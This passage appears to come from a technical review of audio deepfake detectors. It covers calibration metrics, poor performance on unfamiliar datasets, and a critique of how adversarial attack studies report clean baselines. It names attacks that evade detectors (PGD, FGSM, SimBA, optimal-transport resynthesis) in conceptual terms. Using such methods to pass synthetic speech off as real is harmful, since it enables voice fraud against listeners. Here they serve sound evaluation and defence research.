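C_llr = [mean of ln(1 + e^(−s)) over real speech + mean of ln(1 + e^s) over spoofed speech] / (2 ln 2)

Each term penalises scores that favour the wrong class, and the penalty grows with the detector's confidence. A detector that always outputs zero gets a C_llr of 1, and lower is better.

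In the Gaussian example, the log-likelihood ratio on the original data is four times the raw score, so the actual DCF uses a raw threshold of −0.16. Keeping that calibration for every condition gives these results, with the two error rates measured at the original threshold of 0:

| Condition | EER | False acceptance | False rejection | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF | C_llr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
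| Original data, no attack | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Attack raises spoofed scores | 15.9% | 50% | 2.3% | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| New data lowers real scores | 15.9% | 2.3% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.31 |
| Codec lowers all scores | 2.3% | <0.01% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.83 | 1.26 |

Only the actual DCF, C_llr and the fixed-threshold error rates reveal the codec's effect. C_llr can't distinguish the attack from the new data. The actual DCF differs between them, but only because β gives more weight to false rejection, and a reader who saw only 0.59 or 0.86 couldn't tell which error had increased. The separate error rates show which error increased but not why, since a better voice generator could raise spoofed scores without any attack. The evaluator therefore still needs a clean baseline on the same recordings.

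The difference between the actual and minimum DCF shows how much of the cost a better threshold would remove. A better threshold would remove 0.77 of the codec's 0.83 but only 0.17 of the attack's 0.59, because most of the attack's cost comes from overlap between real and spoofed scores.

A large difference between the minimum and actual DCF may also come from the scale of a detector's scores. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best ASVspoof 5 entry among those allowed to use outside training data had an EER of 2.59% and a minimum DCF of 0.075, but an actual DCF of 1.0. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so every recording scored above the threshold of −0.64 and the detector accepted them all. Fourteen of the 34 entries in that part of the challenge had an actual DCF of 1.0. The organisers had encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them. If someone attacked one of these detectors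 and reported only the actual DCF afterwards, readers could mistake the mismatch between scores and threshold for the effect of a highly successful attack.

*SpAArSIST* (Firc, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 variants of an AASIST-based detector on ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild. The variant with the lowest In-the-Wild EER, 2.26%, had an actual DCF of 1.88 there, close to the value for rejecting everything. The variant's actual DCF was also high, at 1.90, on ASVspoof 5, the collection it was trained on, so unfamiliar data does not seem to be the cause. These figures need some caution because the same variant's C_llr on ASVspoof 5 was 0.47, whereas the formula above gives at least 0.77 if every real recording scores below −0.64. The two metrics may have been computed from differently scaled scores or with different thresholds.

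Calibration can fix a mismatch of scale, but it may not carry over to new fakes. *WeDefense* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for detecting fake audio, gives results for detectors calibrated on the ASVspoof 5 development set. Calibration reduced one detector's actual DCF from 0.74 to 0.28 on that set, but only from 0.89 to 0.72 on the evaluation set, which contains different voice generators. Some of the remaining DCF may come from fakes that are harder to separate at any threshold, but confirming this would require the minimum DCF on the evaluation set.

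## How spoofing detectors perform on unfamiliar data without an attack

A spoofing detector can have an equal error rate (EER) of 1% on recordings from the same collection as its training data and over 40% on recordings from another collection, even when nobody has altered them to mislead it. An attack study that uses the second collection therefore starts with a detector that already performs poorly.

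### The In-the-Wild test

Khan, Malik and colleagues surveyed the field in *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) and found that developers had typically evaluated a detector on a single dataset.

Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, tested how far such results carried over to other data. They rebuilt 12 detector designs and trained them on the training and development parts of ASVspoof 2019. For the in-domain test they used the dataset's evaluation part, which contains voice generators absent from the training data but draws on the same corpus of studio recordings. For the cross-dataset test they assembled In-the-Wild, which has 20.7 hours of real and 17.2 hours of fake speech of 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities. They took the fakes from 219 published files openly advertised as deepfakes, then looked for real clips of the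 same people with similar background noise, style and emotion.

RawNet2's equal error rate (EER) rose from 3.2% on the ASVspoof evaluation data to 37.8% on In-the-Wild, and RawGAT-ST's rose from 1.2% to 37.2%. These were among the better results. More than 40 of the 56 combinations of design, input features and clip length had an In-the-Wild EER above 50%, and the worst reached 91%.

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs could differ widely. For RawPC, another detector that reads the raw waveform, the standard deviation between runs was 0.4 percentage points in-domain and 12.2 points on In-the-Wild. Two training runs of the same detector can therefore perform almost the same on familiar data but have quite different clean baselines on unfamiliar data.

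Training on more data of the same kind barely helped. When Müller and colleagues added the ASVspoof evaluation part to the training data of the detector that did best on In-the-Wild, its EER on In-the-Wild fell from 33.9% to 33.1%.

### Clean error rates since 2022

Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, ran released copies of 12 open detectors on 14 test sets. A later snapshot of their leaderboard appears in *Teffic-Audio* (2026), a report by Lin, Wang and colleagues on a detector they trained on many collections. The first four rows below come from Dowerah and colleagues, the last two from the Teffic-Audio report (EERs in per cent):

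| Detector | Training data | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2019 | 4.6 | 49.0 | 40.7 |
| RawGAT-ST | ASVspoof 2019 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 40.3 |
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.8 | 43.0 | 35.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 + AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 16.2 |
| AASIST, retrained | Many collections | 16.2 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Teffic-Audio | Many collections | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

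A separately trained copy of AASIST in *WST-Graph* (2026) also did poorly on In-the-Wild, with an EER of 45.4%. Results for the other two older detectors, RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST, are less consistent. They scored 11 and 15 points worse here than in Müller and colleagues' tests. Even on ASVspoof 2019, RawNet2's EER is 4.6% in the 2025 paper and 33.0% in the 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard. An attack study that takes its clean RawNet2 figure from the literature could therefore be off by almost 30 points.

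Attack studies often use WaveFake, a collection of speech rebuilt by neural vocoders, but it is not among the 14 test sets, so the leaderboard has no clean AASIST figure for it. The closest substitute is LibriSeVoc, which also consists of real recordings and vocoded copies. AASIST's EER on LibriSeVoc was 37.7%, but this is a poor baseline for WaveFake because the two datasets differ in their vocoders and real speech.

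The recent progress in the table seems to have two causes. Putting a self-supervised speech model in front of AASIST's classifier, with the same deepfake training data, cut the In-the-Wild EER from 43.0% to 11.2%. Broader training data cut it further. In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained self-supervised models on 56,000 hours of real speech and 18,000 hours of speech with artificial traces. Their largest model reached 1.23% on In-the-Wild without training on any of it. A large training collection isn't strictly necessary, since a detector that Firc and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 5 alone had an In-the-Wild EER of 4.6% before they modified it.

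Some of the leaderboard's low figures are not purely cross-dataset results. Teffic-Audio's training data include the official training parts of several test sets, though not In-the-Wild. The lowest In-the-Wild EER in the snapshot is 0.03%, from MoLEx, a proprietary detector whose EER on the CodecFake collection was 32.4%. The snapshot doesn't list training data, so it is unclear whether In-the-Wild was unfamiliar data for MoLEx.

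Broader training can also improve results on some datasets while worsening them on others. The retrained AASIST in the table does well on In-the-Wild but has an EER of 16.2% on ASVspoof 2019, where the original was nearly perfect. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), adding ASVspoof 5 training data improved results on some test sets but worsened them on In-the-Wild and even on ASVspoof 5 itself. In-domain results do little to predict these effects. Across the 22 variants that Firc and colleagues tested, EERs ranged from 4.5% to 7.8% on ASVspoof 5 and from 2.3% to 25.4% on In-the-Wild.

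In-the-Wild may now be too easy a test. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains recordings in more than 50 languages, collected in 2024 from social media and deepfake detection platforms. On four-second segments of these recordings, the best model that Ge and colleagues tested without further training had an EER of 25.8%, while AASIST had an EER of 55.2%.

Clip length accounts for part of the error on unfamiliar data. In *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?* (2025), a detector with no training on Deepfake-Eval-2024 had an equal error rate of 27.2% on four-second clips and 14.9% on 50-second clips. Fine-tuning on 29 hours of the collection's training data lowered these rates to 12.2% and 9.0%. If an evaluator cuts recordings to four seconds for an attack, the baseline also needs to be measured on four-second clips.

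### Why detectors fail on new collections

Two datasets usually differ in many ways, so a high cross-dataset EER doesn't show which difference caused it. Comparisons that change only one or two things make the cause easier to identify.

One part of ASVspoof 2021 allows a fairly close comparison for telephone transmission. It has the same numbers of speakers and voice generators as the 2019 evaluation set, but its recordings passed through real telephone systems, according to *Generalized Fake Audio Detection via Deep Stable Learning* (2024). The effect of transmission evidently depends a great deal on the detector. In Dowerah and colleagues' results, AASIST's EER rises from 0.8% on the 2019 set to 11.5% on the telephone recordings, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% with wav2vec 2.0 as its front end.

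Lin, Wang and colleagues compared a version of Teffic-Audio trained with a few simulated distortions to one trained with a much wider set, including codec compression and lost packets. With the wider set, the EER on ASVspoof 5 fell from 17.8% to 1.4%, while the In-the-Wild EER barely changed. The wider set also added reverberation, background noise and pitch changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to codec compression alone.

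Recording conditions can affect detection error even when the fakes stay the same. Kwok and colleagues paired their fakes with real speech from meetings, recorded once through headsets and once through a single distant microphone. With the distant microphone, one detector's average EER rose from 7% to 14%, while the other two stayed at 11% and 14%. Dowerah and colleagues added simulated room reverberation to ASVspoof 5, which raised the EERs of three detectors by about half.

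Many voice generators end with a vocoder, which turns a description of the sound into a waveform and leaves traces in it. A detector may learn the traces of the vocoders in its training data and miss others. LibriSeVoc tests this well because vocoding keeps the speaker and words of the original recording. AASIST's 37.7% there suggests that it had learned little about vocoders in general. Training on vocoded speech seems to help. Of the three detectors that Kwok and colleagues compared, the one trained partly on such speech had an EER of 64% against the hardest voice generator, averaged over nine sets of real speech, compared with 86% and 87% for the others. That detector also differed in its classifier and training method, so the extra data may explain only part of the gap.

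Researchers also disagree about whether speech counts as fake after a neural codec has compressed it and rebuilt it with a neural network. CodecFake labels rebuilt recordings as fake, and every open detector in the 2025 paper had an EER of at least 33% on that dataset. Ge and colleagues use codec speech for training but say it should not count as deepfake speech. By their definition, a detector is correct when it accepts a real person's voice after codec compression.

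New voice generators, the most obvious explanation, can't fully account for detectors' errors on unfamiliar data. As *AASIST* (2021) describes, the ASVspoof 2019 training data contain fakes from six generators and the evaluation data contain fakes from 13, yet AASIST's EER is below 1%. It performs well on new generators when the rest of the collection is familiar. Berisha and colleagues grouped Kwok and colleagues' results by the year in which each set of fakes appeared, and found low errors for 2019 and 2021, modest ones for 2022 and a sharp rise for 2024. However, the 2024 fakes also come from different collections, so their age may not be the only reason for the rise.

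Silence at the ends of recordings is another possible cause. If the fakes in a collection start with less silence than the real recordings, a detector can do well by measuring the silence, but this shortcut will fail wherever the pattern is different. Müller and colleagues warn that ASVspoof 2019's evaluation recordings share properties with its training recordings. As a precaution, Firc and colleagues remove the opening silence from training recordings with a probability of one half, but they don't report results without this step. Trimming the silence from both the real and fake recordings in an existing test set and scoring them again would be a more direct check.

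### A benchmark with clean and attacked results

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and colleagues (2025) report clean (no-attack) results for every detector and dataset they attack. They trained six detectors that take raw audio as input (R1 to R6) and six that take spectrograms (S1 to S6) on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake. They tested all 12 on those three datasets and on two unseen ones, ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake. Four of the eight attacks are ordinary signal changes, such as pitch shifting and filtering. The other four, including FGSM and PGD, use the detector's gradients.

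These are the average EERs of the raw-audio detectors on the oldest and newest ASVspoof sets, with the rise over the clean EER:

| Condition | ASVspoof 2019 | Rise | ASVspoof 5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | – | 43% | – |
| Pitch shifting | 16% | 6 points | 65% | 22 points |
| Filtering | 25% | 15 points | 61% | 18 points |
| Added noise | 22% | 12 points | 71% | 28 points |
| FGSM | 40% | 30 points | 81% | 38 points |
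| PGD | 80% | 70 points | 91% | 48 points |

Under pitch shifting, the EER is 49 points higher on ASVspoof 5 than on ASVspoof 2019, but 33 of those points were already there without the attack. Without the baseline in the top row, the whole difference could be mistaken for an effect of pitch shifting. Under PGD, the EER is also higher on ASVspoof 5, but the attack added more error on ASVspoof 2019, where the detectors had more accuracy to lose.

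Pitch shifting has a real effect on ASVspoof 5 that poor clean performance can't explain. The average AUC falls from 0.58 to 0.30, and the EER ends at 65%. If the shift had only removed the cues the detectors relied on, the AUC would have ended near 0.5 and the EER near 50%. Instead, the detectors tend to rate spoofed speech as more genuine than real speech.

It is harder to say whether pitch shifting does more damage on unfamiliar data. If real and fake scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier examples, the distance between their means in standard deviations is −2Φ⁻¹(EER), or √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Calculated from the EERs, this distance falls by 0.6 on ASVspoof 2019 and 1.1 on ASVspoof 5 after pitch shifting. Calculated from the AUCs (0.98 to 0.90, and 0.58 to 0.30), it falls by 1.1 and 1.0. The calculation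 is rough because it uses averages over six detectors, but it shows that the 22-point rise in EER may not mean a stronger attack than the 6-point rise.

The ASVspoof 5 baseline isn't entirely free of attacks either, because some of the fakes in that evaluation set were adversarially filtered. Part of the 43% may come from those filters.

### What the printed baselines reveal

Filtering made some detectors better. R1's average AUC over the five datasets rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and its average EER fell from 21% to 12%. R5 and R6 also improved, with R6's EER on CodecFake falling from 34% to 6%, but R4's average EER rose from 34% to 84%. The average EER across all six detectors rose from 30% to 42%, which Uddin and colleagues describe as a substantial degradation, although half of the detectors improved. They attribute the relative robustness of R1 and R5 to better modelling of time and stronger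 features. But a detector that improves under an attack hasn't resisted it in the usual sense. If only the fakes were filtered, the filter may have left a trace that made them easier to detect. It is unclear from the paper whether the real recordings were also filtered.

The baselines also contradict Uddin and colleagues' claim that their detectors "generalize well" to ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake. On WaveFake, the claim is fair for the spectrogram detectors, which have an average EER of 12%, and for R1, which has 10%, but the other five raw-audio detectors have EERs of 38% to 49%. On ASVspoof 5, the average EER is 43% for the raw-audio detectors and 41% for the spectrogram detectors, and no detector gets below 36%. Someone who read only the text would assume that the detectors worked on both datasets until they were attacked.

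Some of the printed figures can't be right. At an EER of e, the ROC curve passes through the point where false acceptance is e and correct acceptance is 1 − e. Because the curve never falls, the AUC must lie between (1 − e)² and 1 − e². R4's clean result on ASVspoof 2019 has an AUC of 0.98 and an EER of 21%, but the AUC could be at most 0.96 at that EER. That makes the 10% baseline in the table slightly doubtful. The raw-audio results under pitch shifting all fall within these bounds, but 14 of the 30 spectrogram results don't, even allowing for rounding. Averaging over several attack strengths wouldn't put results outside them.

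The spectrogram results under gradient attacks have other problems. On ASVspoof 5, each detector has exactly the same AUC and EER under all four attacks. Across all five datasets, 38 of the 40 figures for S6 equal the average for the other five spectrogram detectors, perhaps because of a mistake in compiling the table. Subtracting a baseline from these numbers would not give a meaningful attack effect. For the same reason, S6's apparent improvement on ASVspoof 5 under pitch shifting, from an EER of 40% to 11%, may be unreliable.

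### Whether the clean and attacked recordings match

Uddin and colleagues never say that their clean and attacked results come from the same recordings. They report testing on the official test splits of all five datasets, but later describe the clean data as 10,000 randomly selected samples from WaveFake, and the figure they cite there shows results on CodecFake. If they attacked a random sample but took the baseline from a full test set, the choice of recordings could explain some of the difference between clean and attacked results.

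The splits are unclear as well. ASVspoof 2021 consists only of evaluation data, so training on it requires splitting those recordings, and the paper doesn't explain how this was done. Ge and colleagues list no real speech for WaveFake, because its fakes are vocoded copies of recordings from other collections. Calculating an EER requires real speech, and Uddin and colleagues don't say where theirs came from.

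The reporting of attack strength is also incomplete. The attacks shifted pitch up or down by 1, 5 or 12 semitones (a full octave), but the results table gives one figure per detector and dataset and doesn't specify which shifts each figure covers.

Mismatched recordings seem unlikely to explain the largest effects. PGD raised the average EER of the raw-audio detectors on ASVspoof 2019 from 10% to 80%, and two samples from the same test set are unlikely to differ by that much. A mismatch could more easily explain the 6-point rise under pitch shifting. The researchers would have to publish each recording's score with and without the attack to settle the question.

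## Two studies in which the clean reference changes the conclusion

Unlike Uddin and colleagues, who gave a clean result for every dataset, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, attacked spoofing detectors on three datasets but gave clean results for only one. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who attacked spoofing detectors in 2019.)

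### One baseline for three datasets

The team trained four detectors on ASVspoof 2019. Without an attack, the EER on its test set was 0.83% for AASIST, 0.99% for AASIST-L (a smaller version), 3.29% for RawGAT-ST and 4.88% for RawNet2. Liu and colleagues say these figures closely match those in the original papers. The EER for RawGAT-ST is about three times the 1.1% that Dowerah and colleagues measured, but all four EERs are low.

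They then attacked 100 recordings drawn at random from each of three collections: the ASVspoof 2019 test set, WaveFake and In-the-Wild. Their attack success rate is the share of attacked recordings that get past the detector, including any that got past it before the attack. They call all three collections synthetic and presumably drew only fakes, but ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild also contain real speech. Any real recordings in the samples would inflate the success rate.

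Two white-box attacks, PGD and a repeated version of FGSM, succeeded almost 100% of the time on WaveFake and In-the-Wild. On ASVspoof 2019, PGD succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, depending on its step size. The black-box attack, SimBA, tries random changes and keeps those that make the detector less confident that the recording is fake. SimBA succeeded more than 90% of the time on WaveFake and In-the-Wild. On ASVspoof 2019, it succeeded almost 100% of the time against RawNet2, but only about 60% against the other three detectors.

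Liu and colleagues conclude from this that detectors are more robust on fakes from the voice generators in their training data. But the ASVspoof 2019 test set also includes new generators, so new generators can't explain the whole difference. WaveFake and In-the-Wild are different datasets, so the higher success rates on them could come from the attacks, clean error or both.

### Fakes that pass before the attack begins

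The white-box procedure, as printed, changes a fake recording once before checking whether the detector accepts it, while the black-box procedure checks first. If the detector already accepts the fake, the black-box procedure stops, returns the recording unaltered and counts it as a success.

Including fakes that the detector already accepted could also inflate the attacked audio's quality score. Liu and colleagues measured quality with ViSQOL, an automatic score of how similar two recordings sound, and treated anything above 3 as reasonable. An unaltered recording is identical to its original, so it scores at or near the maximum of 5. Suppose a detector accepts 40 of 100 fakes before the attack, and the attack flips the other 60 at an average quality of 2.6. The average over all 100 is about 3.6, which is above the threshold, although the average for the recordings that the attack changed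 is below it.

Query counts have the same problem. A fake that passes at the start needs only one counted query, which lowers any average. Liu and colleagues instead plot the success rate against the number of queries allowed, from 1,000 to 7,500, and the fakes that already pass raise and flatten the whole curve. If 80 of 100 fakes pass at the start, and the attack flips half of the remaining 20 within 1,000 queries and three quarters within 7,500, the success rate rises from 90% to 95%. The attack therefore looks nearly finished after 1,000 queries, when its flip rate is only 50%.

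The white-box attacks also stop at the first success, so they usually take only one small step on a fake that already passes. This may partly explain why they reach their maximum success rate within 50 steps.

Listeners also judged whether the attacked and original recordings sounded like the same speaker. For PGD against RawNet2 on WaveFake, the average rating was a perfect 1.000 with no spread, as one would expect if most of those recordings had barely changed, although the other PGD ratings are nearly as high, at 0.967 or above. The SimBA ratings don't help, because all 12 ratings and their spreads are identical to those for the repeated FGSM attack, so one of the two tables is probably a copy of the other.

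The printed black-box procedure also contains a mistake. It never stores the changes it is meant to keep, so following it literally would return every recording unaltered, and the attack success rate would equal the clean false acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues almost certainly ran something else, since a 60% success rate on ASVspoof 2019 would otherwise be hard to explain for detectors with clean EERs of 1% to 3%. Their code may also differ from the printed procedure in how it handles fakes that passed before the attack, but their definition of success includes those fakes, and they don't mention removing them.

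### What published error rates can settle

The printed attacks succeed when the detector labels a recording "real" under a fixed decision rule, so the missing baselines are the clean false acceptance rates under that rule. Clean EERs from other studies, such as AASIST's 43.0% on In-the-Wild in the leaderboard results, can't fill this gap because EER is measured at its own threshold.

An EER does limit the error rates possible at other thresholds. Raising the threshold above the EER point cannot reduce false rejection, and lowering it cannot reduce false acceptance, so at any threshold a detector with an EER of 43% accepts at least 43% of fakes or rejects at least 43% of real speech. If AASIST's errors on In-the-Wild were mostly false acceptances, many of the 100 fakes would have passed without an attack, but perhaps almost none would have if the errors were mostly false rejections. Zhou and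 Wang found mostly false rejections in a related detector, which accepted only 0.3% of In-the-Wild fakes at its ASVspoof 2019 threshold.

The table shows what 90% and 100% success would mean for 100 fakes, depending on how many the detector accepted before the attack. It assumes that the detector still accepts those fakes afterward, which is true for the black-box procedure because it doesn't modify them.

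| Accepted before attack | Flips at 90% success | Flip rate | Flips at 100% success | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90% | 100 | 100% |
| 43 | 47 | 82% | 57 | 100% |
| 75 | 15 | 60% | 25 | 100% |
| 90 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 100% |

The white-box results hold up fairly well. If every attacked fake passes, the attack must have flipped every fake that the detector caught before, however few there were. The main uncertainty is how many it caught. With 57 flips out of 57, the 95% Wilson interval for the flip rate starts at 94%, but with 10 out of 10 it starts at 72%. A success rate slightly below 100% is also weak evidence if the clean error was nearly as high. At 98% success and 95% clean error, the flip rate would be only 60%.

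The black-box comparison between datasets is much weaker. AASIST's success rate of about 60% on ASVspoof 2019 corresponds to a flip rate of about 60%, assuming that the fixed rule accepts few fakes on that dataset, as the low EER suggests. On In-the-Wild, a success rate of 90% would give the same flip rate if the detector had accepted 75 of the 100 fakes before the attack. The attack was more effective on In-the-Wild if the detector had accepted fewer than 75, and less effective if it had accepted more. The published EER is consistent with either. The WaveFake results are even harder to interpret, because the EERs of Uddin and colleagues' raw-audio detectors on that dataset ranged from 10% to 49%, and those detectors had different training data.

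One comparison between detectors can be made without the missing baselines. On ASVspoof 2019, the black-box attack succeeded against RawNet2 almost every time but against the others only about 60% of the time. A few points of clean error can't explain a gap of around 40 points. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable detectors are more robust, but that evidence depends largely on RawNet2. They found AASIST-L the most robust of the four, although its clean EER was slightly higher than AASIST's.

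### Transfer results that may need no attack

The missing baselines matter most for Liu and colleagues' transfer attacks between the four detectors. On WaveFake, RawNet2 was extremely vulnerable to every attack they used. On In-the-Wild, AASIST and AASIST-L were more vulnerable than the other two.

High clean error would produce results like RawNet2's. If RawNet2 accepted 85% of WaveFake fakes before any attack, and the transferred changes had no effect on it, every transfer test against it would have a success rate of about 85%, regardless of which attack or detector produced the recordings. Liu and colleagues come close to this explanation when they say that transferability depends on how capable the target detector is on the audio being tested.

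Published EERs explain the In-the-Wild pattern less well. AASIST has a lower clean EER on In-the-Wild than RawNet2 or RawGAT-ST on the leaderboard, so ranking the three by EER would make it the least vulnerable. It could still accept the most fakes if its errors under the fixed rule were mostly false acceptances. Alternatively, the attacks may transfer better to AASIST.

Early stopping creates a second difficulty. When the detector used to prepare the attack already accepts a fake, the black-box procedure as printed passes it to the target unaltered, and any error the target makes is clean error. This would happen rarely on ASVspoof 2019 but could happen often on unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues report that black-box attacks transfer better on ASVspoof 2019 than on the other collections, but the difference may instead arise because fewer of the recordings from the other collections were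 altered.

The transfer results on ASVspoof 2019 are more informative. Black-box attacks transferred much better than white-box ones, and because clean EERs were below 5%, clean error can explain little of the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because black-box attacks tend to make larger changes, which seems plausible.

The distinction affects their advice to keep the composition of a detector's training data secret. They recommend this because the transfer results suggest that an attacker gains a lot from using an unfamiliar voice generator. If those results mostly reflect clean error, the attacker needs no adversarial attack and can choose a generator whose speech the detector misses. Secrecy might still help, but training on more varied speech, which they also recommend, would address the problem more directly than defending against small alterations.

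Running the 100 unaltered recordings from each dataset through all four detectors would have settled most of this, and would have taken only 1,200 detector scores, far fewer than the attacks required.

### An attack that makes older fakes easier to detect

In *Discrete Optimal Transport is a Strong Audio Adversarial Attack*, Selitskiy, Shahriyar and Prakasan (2025) reported error rates for the same kinds of fake audio with and without their attack. In the 2026 revision, they state that the attack substantially increases detectors' equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. Their baselines support this for one of their two detectors and contradict it for the other.

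The attack uses WavLM to represent each short frame of a fake as a list of numbers. It then matches these to frames of real speech using optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of points with the smallest total distance between them, and replaces each frame with an average of its best matches. A vocoder called HiFi-GAN turns the result into a waveform. The attack does not use the detector and has no fixed limit on how much it may change a recording.

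Selitskiy and colleagues tested two copies of AASIST, one trained on ASVspoof 2019 and one on ASVspoof 5. They applied the attack to fakes from the 13 generators in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data, labelled A07 to A19, using real speech from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings. These are the EERs in per cent, with unweighted averages in the last row:

| Generator | 2019 detector, unaltered | 2019 detector, attacked | ASVspoof 5 detector, unaltered | ASVspoof 5 detector, attacked |
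|---|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 33.28 | 4.39 |
| A08 | 0.42 | 3.70 | 19.90 | 4.23 |
| A09 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 7.79 | 2.92 |
| A10 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 39.42 | 6.39 |
| A11 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 5.65 | 5.40 |
| A12 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 55.41 | 7.40 |
| A13 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 65.51 | 6.38 |
| A14 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 15.34 | 4.34 |
| A15 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 7.30 | 3.94 |
| A16 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 71.97 | 11.37 |
| A17 | 1.26 | 13.34 | 73.26 | 17.69 |
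| A18 | 2.61 | 12.26 | 77.73 | 24.19 |
| A19 | 0.65 | 12.98 | 72.57 | 19.02 |
| Average | 0.7 | 3.8 | 41.9 | 9.1 |

Under attack, the ASVspoof 5 detector's EER fell for all 13 generators, so by this measure the attack made the fakes easier for it to detect. The 2019 detector's average EER rose, mostly because of three generators. For eight of the others, the change was less than 0.7 points. A reader who saw only the attacked columns would conclude that the attack is more effective against the ASVspoof 5 detector.

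An EER doesn't normally show what happens at a fixed threshold, but two EERs can when the real recordings stay the same. The attack raised the 2019 detector's EER for A17 from 1.26% to 13.34%. False rejection at the EER threshold rose by the same amount, and since the real recordings hadn't changed, the threshold must have moved up. At least as many attacked fakes pass at the old, lower threshold as at the new one, so the attack raised false acceptance at the old threshold from 1.26% to at least 13.34%.

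For A18 and the ASVspoof 5 detector, the same reasoning shows the opposite effect: the attack reduced false acceptance by more than 53 points at the new EER threshold. That threshold is lower than the old one, and 24.19% of the attacked fakes pass at it. Before the attack, 77.73% passed at the old threshold, so at least that many would have passed at the new one. The effect might be different at a much stricter threshold, but checking that would require the individual scores.

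Selitskiy and colleagues recognise that the attack's EER against the ASVspoof 5 detector is relatively low. In their summary table, however, they compare the pooled EER for the attacked fakes (7.9% for the 2019 detector, 11.2% for the ASVspoof 5 detector) with EERs for single generators instead of the EER for the same fakes before the attack. It is also unclear which recordings they altered, because they say the fakes came from the development part of ASVspoof 2019, but generators A07 to A19 belong to the evaluation part.

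They also report that the attack remains effective after they fine-tuned the ASVspoof 5 detector partly on attacked speech. Its pooled EER did stay high, rising from 11.2% to 12.6%. But on A18, the only older generator with a clean figure after fine-tuning, the detector again did better on attacked fakes than on unaltered ones, with an EER of 14.7% compared with 45.0%.

### Whether the vocoder explains the drop

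Selitskiy and colleagues attribute the low figures to the vocoder. They say that most of the fakes in the ASVspoof 5 training data came from HiFi-GAN, which their attack also uses to rebuild the waveform. A detector trained on those data may have learned to recognise the vocoder's traces, which the attack adds to fakes that lacked them.

One of the paper's comparisons makes this more plausible. The attack moves fakes towards LibriSpeech, but a version that uses real speech from ASVspoof 2019 has an even lower pooled EER against the ASVspoof 5 detector, 7.3%. LibriSpeech and ASVspoof 5 draw on the same source of audiobook recordings, so the detector might do better on the LibriSpeech version because those fakes resemble speech it knows. The ASVspoof 2019 result shows that audiobook speech isn't necessary for a low EER, and both versions use the same vocoder.

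Fine-tuning gives mixed evidence. Fine-tuning the 2019 detector on attacked examples cut its pooled EER on attacked speech from 7.9% to 0.2%, so the processing leaves traces that a detector can learn. But fine-tuning the ASVspoof 5 detector on attacked examples and some of ASVspoof 5's adversarial fakes raised its EER on attacked speech for ten of the 13 generators. Vocoder traces don't explain that increase. The added adversarial fakes or the fine-tuning procedure may have weakened something the detector had relied on.

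The explanation also does little to show why the 2019 detector performs poorly on A17, A18 and A19. All 13 sets of fakes went through the same vocoder, which was not in the detector's training data, yet most of the EERs barely changed. Both detectors have their highest EERs on attacked speech from these three generators, so the original fakes must contribute something that remains after the processing.

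A17 to A19 are the voice-conversion systems in the set, which start from recordings of real people, whereas the other generators start from text. When Selitskiy and colleagues used their method to convert real recordings of other speakers to target speakers' voices, the 2019 detector had an EER of 29.7%. When they used real speech from the target speakers to alter the existing fakes, its EERs for A17 to A19 rose to between 25% and 26%, while no other generator's exceeded 5%. Perhaps the timing and intonation of a real speaker carry through the processing and mislead the detector, though these results alone can't show which properties matter.

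A control that rebuilds the same fakes without the optimal transport step would show how much of the change comes from resynthesis. Without that control, the results show only the effect of the whole procedure, and the vocoder explanation remains a reasonable guess.

Their other explanation, that the attack works by moving fakes towards real speech, fits the reported distances badly. They used the Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares how two sets of recordings are distributed in the features of an audio model. After the attack, the distance from fakes to LibriSpeech fell from 4.7 to 0.5, but the distance to the real speech in ASVspoof 2019 rose from 1.3 to 3.4. The attacked fakes were therefore harder for the 2019 detector to detect despite being further from its real speech, and easier for the ASVspoof 5 detector to detect despite being much closer to the type of real speech it was trained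 on. The comparison is only rough, because the distance doesn't use the detectors' own features and the measured fakes came from other generators, A01 to A06.

### Transferability or mismatched real speech

On the unaltered datasets, Selitskiy and colleagues also found that the ASVspoof 5 detector does badly on many older fakes, but the 2019 detector has EERs of only 0.1% to 1.9% on 15 kinds of fake from ASVspoof 5. They attribute this asymmetry to adversarial transferability, the property that transfer attacks exploit.

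That term doesn't fit the older fakes. Wang and colleagues state that ASVspoof 5 was the first edition to include adversarial attacks. A07 to A19 are therefore ordinary synthetic and converted speech that nobody had optimised against a detector, and the ASVspoof 5 detector's errors on them are clean errors on unfamiliar data.

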